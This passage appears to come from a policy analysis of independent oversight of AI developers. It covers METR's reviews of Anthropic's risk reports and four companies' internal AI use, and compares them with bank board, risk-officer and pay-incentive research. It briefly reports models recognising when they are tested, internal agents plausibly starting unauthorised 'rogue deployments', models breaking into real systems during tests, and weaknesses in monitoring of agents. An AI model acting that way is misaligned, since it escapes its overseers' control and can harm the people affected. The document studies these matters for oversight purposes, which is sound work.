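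The company's own staff found the error, and nothing suggests they had hidden it. They had given a reassuring answer without checking it thoroughly, and checked more carefully when an outsider asked. An early draft of the review listed 23 issues, and the published version listed 12, some of them new. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it largely agreed with METR's review and its internal team's, but published without settling every disagreement because it considered the subject urgent.

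METR could check Anthropic's answers only to a limited extent. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was consistent with the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into its newer models, and it took many other answers on trust. A developer determined to mislead the reviewers could probably have done so.

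In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and again agreed with the overall rating, "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). However, it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident in the rating because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident.

METR's main disagreement was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which might make Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour less reliable. METR had raised this as a significant issue five months earlier. Unlike the hypothetical team, Anthropic had listed this danger, but METR thought the company gave it too little weight both times, and an outside reviewer has no power to make a company accept its objections.

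### Four companies and the right to leave quietly

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended outside review to Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. It assessed the companies' internal use of AI rather than a document they had written, so METR could choose which risks to examine. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of confidential information. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

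The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact confidential information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also withdraw at any point before approving the use of their information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. This could bias the results, since a company with embarrassing findings has the most reason to withdraw. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and withdrew.

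METR wrote that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and its judgment calls. It pushed back on relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk. An editor might cut such claims from any report, but a reviewer that needs to be invited back will judge more claims to fit that description.

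### An eleven-month gap that no reviewer saw

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a much bigger mistake than any in the staff survey. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models to help train them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access, and that many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out a dangerous person. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so nobody was reviewing the conversations.

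Anthropic later used a model to search everything the contractors had typed, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62, plus a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but that it makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

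The February risk report omitted the contractor platforms. METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's risk assessment that spring, but not the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where the omission mattered. Even a reviewer of those sections would have had trouble noticing that a set of users was missing, because reviewers mostly examine the arguments a company has made. To find the gap, someone would have had to list every way to access the models and check the filters on each, which is closer to an internal audit than to a review of a report.

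Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". It also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The company attributed this to recent incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". So insiders can revise a reassuring judgment, at least after public failures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considered the change too small and leaned towards "medium". It is hard to say who is right because the company has not defined its ratings precisely.

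Anthropic also had an instance of its model Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to internal documents and staff discussions. The review took 24 minutes. The model wrote that the section was largely faithful but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and it criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating. The model had far better access than METR, but it is not independent because Anthropic trained it.

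According to both The Next Web and Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to order an outside review by the time the August report came out. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should order one next time.

### METR moves inside

METR reviewed two sections of the August report that autumn. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was light and based only on the report's internal version. Anthropic still had the right to veto the review.

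On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the six-member team had company computers and workspace, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis. A METR tester had earlier found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, though none as severe as those the company already knew about.

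Greater access led to a less reassuring finding. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models had been low in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which is roughly the point at which AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. In August, Anthropic had judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

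The public cannot easily check who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions and describe what was redacted. Readers therefore see the conclusions without the figures behind them, as they do when a clinical trial's committee recommends continuing the trial.

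In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further and concluded from the published material that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The answer also affects whether an outside review is required. Anthropic's scaling policy requires one whenever the Trust requests it. Otherwise, the policy requires one only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and redactions prevent readers of the public version from judging the conclusions. The board, the Trust, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can each decide that the redactions are that serious. But the company decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, so unless the Trust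 requests a review, an optimistic judgment about the model also removes the obligation to have outsiders check it.

Even a compulsory review would not block a decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, normally after management has decided, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company says it may later require the outside review to come before the decision. After the cybersecurity incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic in a letter whether it would put comparable training runs on hold until METR, which has no power to halt them, had finished investigating.

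### Who is independent enough?

Anthropic's policy sets three requirements for reviewers. They need experience with dangerous-capability tests and the ways such tests can mislead. They need reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on working with Anthropic and similar companies. They must also have no conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people also cannot be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

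These rules are stricter about owning shares than about dependence. A reviewer could earn most of its revenue from AI developers and still meet the rules, because it would not depend on them "entirely". METR is a nonprofit, but it says its work relies on maintaining strong relationships with the companies it assesses. Losing access to Anthropic would hurt METR even if Anthropic paid it nothing.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw, and close social ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts employees of AI developers. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some METR staff. Anthropic's rules do not cover friendships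 or a shared office.

The objection about authority is correct. The one about social ties has some support from the valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues, where advisers who sat beside their clients seemed more biased than those who never met them, though that difference could have been chance. METR's staff are in a similar position to the first group when they work in Anthropic's offices. Still, the embedded team reached a less favourable conclusion about the research threshold than Anthropic had. One finding does not show that the reviewers will stay sceptical after a year or two inside the company, and so much of the evidence is redacted that nobody else can tell whether their conclusion should have been harsher.

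Anthropic could look for reviewers with weaker ties to it, but few people understand both the models and how tests of them go wrong. The company acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations for this work. METR said in its spring review that it lacked the expertise to judge dangers in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic has since brought in SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. Having more reviewers would make it easier to replace one that became too friendly. But unless someone else assigned the reviewers, a developer could also more easily choose the friendliest, as plants did in Gujarat.

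Proposals for common standards would at least make it clearer what a review involved. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, ranging from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. METR's first sabotage review, which relied on good-faith answers, would rank near the bottom. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. If developers had to meet such a standard, they could no longer settle the terms privately with each reviewer, and a reviewer could refuse a veto or a silent exit without being alone in doing so.

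## Do independent directors and risk officers restrain risk-taking?

A company's directors can stop a release because they have authority over the chief executive, while outside reviewers such as METR can criticise a developer's risk report but cannot block the release. Independent directors are supposed to use that authority without sharing the managers' stake in the outcome. Most large banks also have a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees risk across the bank, and many have a board committee on risk. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested these arrangements at hundreds of banks at once.

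### What makes a director independent

Under New York Stock Exchange rules, most of a listed company's directors must generally be independent, with no material relationship to the company apart from their seat on the board. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, applied a similar definition to 372 American banks. They excluded former executives, executives' relatives and anyone who did other work for the bank, such as its lawyers. Even by this definition, 78 percent of directors on the average board were independent in 2006, and only three banks lacked an independent majority. A lack of independent directors does not explain most of the bank failures in the crisis.

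Independence rules separate directors from managers but not from shareholders. An independent director may own shares and normally has a duty to serve shareholders' interests. Shareholders may want more risk than is good for everyone else.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, funded by $95 billion of deposits and $5 billion from shareholders. It is considering a trade with a 90 percent chance of gaining $3 billion and a 10 percent chance of losing $40 billion. On average, the trade loses $1.3 billion (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 40). But shareholders cannot lose more than their $5 billion, so on average they gain $2.2 billion (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5). Depositors, or the government that insures them, bear the rest of the loss. A director who faithfully served the shareholders would approve the trade. Shareholders in an AI developer also cannot lose more than they invested, however much damage a model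 does.

Directors who want to be cautious may still lack the time or knowledge. Aebi and colleagues studied a smaller group of 85 mostly larger banks in more detail and found that the risk committees met about four times a year. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) looked at the board committees that oversaw risk at 72 large American banks. In 69 percent of the yearly observations, no independent director on the committee had ever worked in finance.

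Directors also depend on managers for information, and the managers may not have it. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that senior managers at some firms had not realised how much of their money was exposed to risky mortgages.

### Did more independent boards protect banks?

*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) examined 296 large banks, insurers and brokerages in 30 countries. Among firms in the same country, after controlling for size, debt and line of business, those with 10 percentage points more independent directors on their boards had stock returns about 4 percentage points lower, on average, between January 2007 and September 2008. The average firm's stock return over that period was −29 percent.

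The poor returns of firms with more independent boards do not seem to reflect greater risk-taking before the crisis. Erkens and colleagues found no significant link between board independence and either the estimated chance of default or the volatility of the share price in that period. But firms with more independent boards raised more new capital during the crisis. Selling shares at depressed prices hurts existing shareholders but makes a bank less likely to collapse. When firms announced such sales, their shares fell by about 2.3 percent relative to the market, while the cost of insuring their debt also fell. When the researchers excluded the 57 firms that had raised capital, the link between independence and poor returns was no longer significant.

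If this explanation is right, the poor returns partly reflect prudence, because the directors reduced risk at shareholders' expense. Judging boards only by share prices would then mistake this prudence for failure. Firms that raised more capital were also less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis, though that evidence is weak.

However, Erkens and colleagues used a crude measure of independence. They counted every director who was not a full-time employee as independent, which could include a retired chief executive or the bank's own lawyer. This could hide a real difference in risk-taking between boards with and without such ties to the bank.

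*Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) examined large banks around the world and also found that those with supposedly better boards had worse returns. It measured boards by a commercial score of how "shareholder-friendly" they were, which covers more than independence. According to the journal article by Beltratti and Stulz, *The credit crisis around the globe* (2012), the banks with such boards had not been less risky beforehand. Banks did better if they had more capital and relied more on deposits than on short-term borrowing. The bank shares that had risen most in 2006 then fell furthest, which suggests that the market had been rewarding risks that later went wrong.

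Findings differ across studies. Aebi and colleagues cite a study by Cornett and co-authors of about 300 American banks, which found that banks with more independent boards performed better in the crisis. They also cite two studies of companies outside banking that found no significant relation between the share of outside directors and the company's value.

### When directors understand the business

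Appointing directors who understand banking may have increased risk-taking rather than restrained it. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it. In a 2010 version of the paper, the link between expertise and poor performance was stronger in larger banks. The researchers also found that banks with more independent directors, expert or not, had lower market-based measures of risk.

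The experts may have supported the trades because they understood how the trades could benefit shareholders. Or banks with complicated, risky businesses may have recruited directors who understood such businesses. The timing in Minton and colleagues' study supports the first explanation only a little, because a bank could have planned its risks before it chose its directors.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more financial experts on the board tended to have weaker risk departments, perhaps because the directors' knowledge made a powerful risk officer seem unnecessary. But they also found that banks did better in the crisis when the committee overseeing risk met often and included someone with financial experience. Both findings could hold if experts behave differently when they are assigned to look for danger, but neither finding is a direct test of this.

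### How powerful was the risk officer?

A chief risk officer works on risk full time and can see far more of the bank than a director can. But a bank can appoint one to satisfy its regulator and then let traders ignore the advice. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore measured the officer's standing as well as whether the bank had one. Their index has six parts:

| Part of the index | Average across banks and years |
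|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 80.6 percent of cases |
| That person is an executive officer | 40.2 percent |
| That person is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5 percent |
| Risk officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31.3 percent |
| An independent director on the committee overseeing risk has financial experience | 30.7 percent |
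| That committee met more often than average | 43.9 percent |

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of the six parts that best captures how they vary together, so the researchers did not have to decide which part mattered most. They had to estimate some risk officers' pay because American companies disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives.

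The study compared the index with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days, or about 13 days a year. That fall averaged 4.7 percent across banks. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11 percent lower tail risk during it, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. Between 1995 and 2010, the same difference in the index was associated with about 5 percent lower tail risk the following year, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.45 percent instead of 4.7.

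That benefit is modest, and it is unclear how the banks achieved it. Banks with stronger risk departments seemed to own fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the link was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

Aebi and colleagues found that from July 2007 to December 2008, banks whose risk officers reported to the board had significantly better stock returns than other banks, and those whose officers reported to the chief executive had significantly worse ones. A risk officer who reports to the board can raise concerns there without first having to persuade the chief executive, whose growth plans are in question. Merely having a risk committee, or a risk officer among the top executives, made no significant difference to returns.

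These results rest on very few banks. Of the 85 in the detailed sample, seven had a risk officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. Returns in the full sample had a standard deviation of about 36 percentage points, so the average of seven banks picked at random would typically differ from the overall average by about 14 points (36/√7). The researchers adjusted for differences in size and funding, but one or two unusual banks could still have strongly affected the results.

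### Did risk officers make banks cautious, or the reverse?

All these studies could overstate how much risk officers restrain banks, because a cautious bank may take fewer risks and, for the same reason, appoint a powerful risk officer. Promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank might then change nothing. The studies could also understate the effect, because a bank planning risky trades may hire a strong risk officer to manage them.

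Ellul and Yerramilli examined how banks responded to heavy losses from Russia's 1998 financial crisis. If banks matched their risk officers to their risks, those with the worst losses should have strengthened their risk departments most. They did not, and their departments remained weaker than other banks' over the following decade. This supports the idea that some banks have a lasting culture of caution, and makes it harder to credit risk officers with restraining risk-taking.

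Comparing each bank with itself in other years partly addresses this problem, because it removes the effect of any culture that stays the same. In this comparison, a one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's index was still followed by about 13 percent lower tail risk. But the comparison cannot rule out that a new chief executive promoted the risk officer and cut risky trades at the same time.

They also used an instrumental variable, something that changes a bank's risk department but should have no other effect on its losses. This was the average increase in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size. A bank might copy its peers, and their decisions in 2000 should not directly affect its own losses in 2008. The estimates again linked strong risk departments to smaller losses. However, the peers were grouped only by size, which also affects how risky a bank is. The researchers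 adjusted for size, but the result depends on that adjustment being right. They acknowledge that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

When the index was split into the risk officer's power and the quality of the board's oversight, neither part had a significant link with tail risk when each bank was compared with itself over time. So even if the whole index measures something that reduces tail risk, the study does not show which part a company should copy.

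The other researchers had fewer ways to rule out other explanations for their results. Aebi and colleagues measured governance at the end of 2006, so crisis losses could not have caused the differences in governance between banks, but they wrote that they had no valid instrumental variable to do the same for other possible causes. Erkens and colleagues argued that the crisis came largely as an outside shock, and they examined boards' actions as well as share prices. But banks had still chosen their own boards, so other differences between banks could have affected the results.

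### When the law required a risk officer

A law that forces banks to change is a cleaner test because the banks do not choose the timing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee with an independent chair and at least one risk expert. Under the act's rules, banks with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee.

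*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compares banks that had to change to comply with the rule with banks above the same size threshold that already complied. It estimates the rule's effect as the change in risk in the first group minus the change in the second. This removes the influence of anything that affected all large banks equally, such as the end of the crisis. The paper also compares banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold.

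Risk fell in both groups of banks, but no further at those that had to set up a committee. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises the final version of the study, which used data up to 2018. Of 120 tests, 3 percent showed significantly lower risk from the new committees and officers, 14 percent showed significantly higher risk, and 83 percent showed no significant effect. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 2.5 percent of tests would show an effect in each direction by chance. The 14 percent is higher than that, but the tests reuse the same banks, so their results are not independent evidence of increased risk.

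The sample was also very small. In the 2019 version, only 14 banks had to change their committees and only four had to appoint a risk officer. Risk rose at those four relative to the others, but one unusual bank could account for much of the difference. With so few banks, the study could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one Ellul and Yerramilli estimated.

The average number of times the word "risk" appeared in banks' yearly filings rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015. But according to Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, the increase was unrelated to the new requirements.

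Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have appointed risk officers without giving them any power. They also describe how managers may feel free to take more risks when they know that someone else is watching for danger. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin proposed this explanation in 2017 after finding that banks used more derivatives once they had hired a chief risk officer. Naval Reactors gave a similar reason for not having a powerful safety office.

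More hopefully, Gontarek and Belghitar (2018) report in *Risk governance* that banks whose boards adopted "risk appetite" practices, which set out how much risk the bank is willing to take, had better performance and lower tail risk. These practices give a risk officer a definite limit to enforce. But this is again a correlation, and cautious boards may be more willing to set limits.

Outside banking, stock exchanges began requiring majority-independent boards after the Enron scandal. Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2009) estimated that chief executives' pay fell 17 percent more at companies that had to change their boards than at those that already complied. Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan (2012) traced 74 percent of that difference to two of the 865 companies in the sample. Pay is a poor measure of risk-taking, but the influence of those two companies is a good reason to be cautious about findings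 based on only four or seven banks.

### What a board safety committee would need

Formal independence did not clearly reduce the risks banks took before the crisis, though it may have made boards quicker to protect the bank once losses began. A safety committee with the same strengths would be much more useful after a warning, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, than against a disaster that came without warning.

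The directors' duties may matter as much as their independence. On paper, OpenAI's rule that safety decisions consider only its mission and the Anthropic trustees' lack of a financial stake both avoid the conflict in the $40 billion trade example. The bank studies cannot show how well these arrangements work, because bank directors normally serve shareholders.

Expertise seems to help only if the experts are looking for reasons to stop. A committee member who has built AI models will notice a weak test that a retired banker would miss, but may also share the developer's enthusiasm for the next model. It would make sense to recruit some members for their knowledge of how tests fail and to judge them on the problems they find.

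The reporting line has the most direct support of the three, but that support comes from only seven banks, and the Dodd-Frank evidence suggests that a formal reporting line is not enough. A developer could strengthen it by having the head of safety report to the committee and giving the committee control over that person's appointment, pay and dismissal. The head of safety could then send the committee raw test results without asking the chief executive first. In the hypothetical release, the committee could hear about the three crashed tests before the launch.

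There are too few frontier developers to repeat the bank studies on them. A committee could instead record each objection from the head of safety, what management wanted to do, and what happened afterwards. The bank studies have no such record, so they cannot show how often risk officers tried to stop a trade or how often the bank heeded them.

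## Can pay rules make people judge risk more carefully?

When a board committee controls the head of safety's pay, a bonus for releasing models on time rewards the optimism the committee is supposed to correct. The committee could remove the bonus, turn it into deferred pay, which the company hands over years later and can reduce in the meantime, or add a clawback, which lets the company recover money it has already paid. Bank regulators have used versions of all three rules, but the rules differ greatly in how much they change the incentive to approve a release.

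### What each rule does to a $100,000 bonus

Suppose the head of safety in the hypothetical release will receive $100,000 if the model goes out and nothing extra if it does not. There is a 2 percent chance that the release will cause visible harm. If it does, the company has a 50 percent chance of recovering the bonus, because the money may be gone or the head of safety may win in court. With this clawback, the expected loss from approving is:

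0.02 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $1,000

Approving is still worth $99,000 more than refusing. For the threat to cancel out the bonus, the penalty would have to be $10 million, which few employees could pay.

Suppose the company instead holds the bonus back for four years and cancels it if harm appears in that time. Someone who discounts future money by 10 percent a year values $100,000 in four years at about $68,000 today. The risk of cancellation lowers that value by only about another $1,400, so nearly all of the drop comes from the wait.

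| Pay rule | Expected gain from approving |
|---|---|
| Bonus paid on release | $100,000 |
| Bonus with a clawback | $99,000 |
| Bonus deferred for four years | $67,000 |
| Same pay whether or not the model goes out | $0 |

A clawback also has the least effect on the most optimistic people, whose judgment it is meant to correct. A head of safety who sincerely puts the chance of harm at 0.2 percent expects to lose only $100. Removing the bonus works whatever the head of safety believes.

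Clawbacks are least effective for the worst outcomes, because someone has to demand the money back and a court has to enforce the demand. Nobody could collect after a catastrophe that destroyed the company or the courts.

### Indian loan officers under three pay schemes

The arithmetic depends on people responding to money, and Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested whether bank staff do. They recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, with a median of ten years' experience, and gave them real applications for small business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid their loans.

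In each session, an officer judged six applications. Four were for loans that borrowers had repaid, one was for a loan that had gone bad, and the lender had rejected the other. The officers did not know this mix. The researchers randomly assigned the pay scheme for each session. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions in all.

The baseline, low-powered scheme paid officers 20 rupees for approving a good loan and 10 for declining any loan. The high-powered scheme paid more for approving a good loan but charged officers for approving a bad one. The origination bonus paid for every approval, however the loan turned out.

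| | Baseline | High-powered | Origination bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for approving a loan that is repaid | 20 rupees | 50 rupees | 20 rupees |
| Pay for approving a loan that goes bad | 0 | −100 rupees | 20 rupees |
| Pay for declining | 10 rupees | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of repayment above which approving pays | 50 percent | 67 percent | Any |
| Applications approved | 72 percent | 69 percent | 84 percent |
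| Bad loans turned down | 28 percent | 39 percent | 19 percent |

The thresholds in the fourth row follow from the payments. Under the high-powered scheme, for example, an officer who thinks a borrower will repay with probability *p* expects 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) rupees from approving, which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds.

Cole and colleagues found that the origination bonus raised approvals by about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between officers. An officer who cared only about the money would have approved every application, but these officers still turned down 16 percent. The researchers think the officers held back out of concern for their careers and reputations.

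The high-powered scheme raised profits by $149 to $176 per approved loan. It also seemed to help officers catch bad loans. In one analysis, they approved 11 percentage points fewer of them, but when the researchers compared the same officers and the same loans, the gap shrank to 6 points and could have been due to chance.

The officers reviewed someone else's old applications in a laboratory, so their mistakes could not hurt a bank. The result for approvals still fits evidence from real lending. Cole and colleagues cite Agarwal and Ben-David's study of an American bank that changed how it paid its loan officers. The study found that rewarding volume led to more risk-taking and worse loans.

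### Did pay change what the officers believed?

An officer who approves a doubtful loan for the bonus may know that it is doubtful. To find out what officers thought, the researchers also had them rate each application from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer borrowers. The ratings did not affect pay, and the researchers told the officers that the experiment's staff would never review the ratings. If officers rated the same loans as safer when they earned more for approving them, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning.

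Cole and colleagues conclude that this happened. Officers on the origination bonus gave overall ratings 0.145 standard deviations higher than officers on the baseline scheme, or a little over 2 points on the scale. This difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, but the difference in the part covering business and financial risk was significant at the usual 5 percent level.

But that comparison does not hold the loans and the officers constant. In a stricter comparison that did, the difference fell to 0.006 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point. With a standard error of 0.04, the plausible range runs from about −0.07 to 0.08, which excludes the original estimate. Cole and colleagues do not discuss this drop. Another version of *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* states that ratings rose in proportion to the reward for lending even in the stricter comparison, but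 it reports the same 0.006 for the origination bonus. The claim may rest on other bonus schemes that the researchers tested.

The experiment shows pay changed decisions, but gives little reason to think it changed beliefs. Even the higher ratings in the looser comparison have other explanations. Officers may have looked less hard for problems, or worried about approving a loan they had given a low rating.

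If pay affects people's beliefs less than their decisions, a company could ask its assessors to rate the risk before anyone discusses the release, and keep the ratings on file. The head of safety in the hypothetical release might then record a high risk and approve the model anyway, and the board could ask why. However, the loan officers' ratings had no consequences, while a high risk rating at an AI developer can delay a launch, so people with a bonus at stake have a reason to understate the risk.

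### What a three-month delay did

In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees of their own money for each extra section of an application they wanted to read, such as the balance sheet or the site visit report. When they were paid immediately, the high-powered scheme led them to read about a quarter of a section more per application than the baseline did (the average was about four sections). When the same pay came three months later, the increase disappeared.

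Deferring pay by only three months weakened the incentive to judge well, and bankers may wait years. That is a problem for anyone who hopes deferred pay will make people more careful. But some of the officers may have needed the money sooner or doubted that they would receive it, and well-paid engineers might be more patient.

Deferring pay may also reduce the harm from a bad incentive. Officers on the origination bonus approved almost as many loans when their pay was delayed, but those loans seemed to be more profitable. The difference was only marginally significant. A company that insists on a release bonus would probably do less damage by delaying it, but would do better to drop it.

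The researchers also tried something close to a clawback. They gave officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, which the officers could lose by approving bad loans. Compared with the ordinary high-powered scheme, this made no significant difference to how much officers read, how many loans they approved or how profitable those loans were. But 200 rupees was less than two hours' wages, so a banker who could lose a year's bonus might well react more strongly.

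Differences between people were larger than the effects of pay. Officers at the 75th percentile of effort read about 45 percent more sections than those at the 25th. Choosing careful assessors may therefore do more than bonuses to make risk judgments careful.

### Bank chiefs who lost fortunes

Many bank chief executives held large amounts of their own banks' shares before the 2007–2008 crisis, so they had far more to lose than 200 rupees. If the prospect of a personal loss makes people judge risk better, these shareholdings should have made them careful.

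Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders. By some measures, these banks did worse. Banks that paid their chief executives more in options or cash bonuses did not do worse. The chief executives did not sell shares in anticipation of the crisis, and they lost enormous sums in it.

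Bhagat and Bolton (2011) quote Fahlenbrach and Stulz's conclusion that "Bank CEO incentives cannot be blamed for the credit crisis". They contrast it with what they call the managerial incentives hypothesis, which holds that pay led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders.

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) challenged the idea that executives had suffered along with their banks. It examined the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers, investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Between 2000 and 2008, the Bear Stearns team took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman team about $1 billion. In a newspaper article, Bebchuk and colleagues wrote that the executives were "richly rewarded for, not financially devastated by" their leadership.

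Both sets of findings can be true, because an executive can sell enough shares to become rich and still hold many more when the price collapses. Bebchuk and colleagues show that executives' large losses at the end do not prove that the earlier incentives were sound, because they had already collected bonuses for profits that later vanished. But the study covered only two banks, and the sums executives received do not show that pay caused the risk-taking.

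Most of the chief executives probably believed that their banks were safe, because they would have had every reason to sell their shares if they had expected a crash. A threatened loss deters only people who think it might happen. The clawback example showed the same weakness with much smaller sums. Founders of AI companies also own large shareholdings, but these don't guarantee that they will see a danger in time.

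### How banks pay the staff who check risk

After the crisis, regulators focused particularly on control staff, such as risk managers and compliance officers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has a principle that firms should pay these staff independently of the business areas they oversee. For example, a risk manager who checks the mortgage desk should not earn more when the desk sells more mortgages.

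The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, has binding *Control Functions* rules that require banks to reward control staff for meeting the objectives of their own jobs and to pay them enough to attract qualified people. The European Union's 2013 banking directive contains almost the same requirements in its section on *Prudential Supervision*.

This comes closer than deferral or a clawback to the last row of the table, where pay is the same whatever the decision. But it separates control staff's pay only from the results of the business they check, not from those of the bank as a whole. British rules also require banks to pay their most important risk-takers, including the chief risk officer, at least half of their bonuses in shares or similar instruments. The chief risk officer cannot earn a bonus for the mortgage desk's profits, but can still gain if those profits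 raise the share price.

The bank studies contain little direct evidence that such rules improve judgment. Ellul and Yerramilli's index, for example, included how much risk officers earned, which is a sign of their standing, but not what their bonuses depended on.

### Britain shortens the wait

Britain had some of the longest deferral periods in the world. Higher-paid senior managers waited up to seven years for the last part of a bonus, and sometimes another year before they could sell the shares in it. In October 2025 the PRA (2025) and the Financial Conduct Authority cut the total from eight years to four. They also let banks start paying the deferred part to the most senior managers after one year instead of three. The regulators argued that the changes would make British banks more competitive while leaving enough time to find problems.

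The regulators also reduced how much banks have to defer. According to the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), banks must now defer 40 percent of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60 percent of anything above that. For a bonus of £1 million:

0.4 × £660,000 + 0.6 × £340,000 = £468,000

Under the old rules, the bank would have had to defer £600,000.

The case for four years rests partly on the PRA's analysis of how long it takes to discover the bad results of a decision. In recent years, people discovered 70 percent of them within four years, but less than half within three. The new payment schedule fits poorly with these figures, because if the bank pays the £468,000 in four equal yearly parts, only £117,000 remains after three years, when most of the bad results are still undiscovered. The 70 percent is probably too high, because an analysis of problems that people have already discovered leaves out those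 that take longest to discover.

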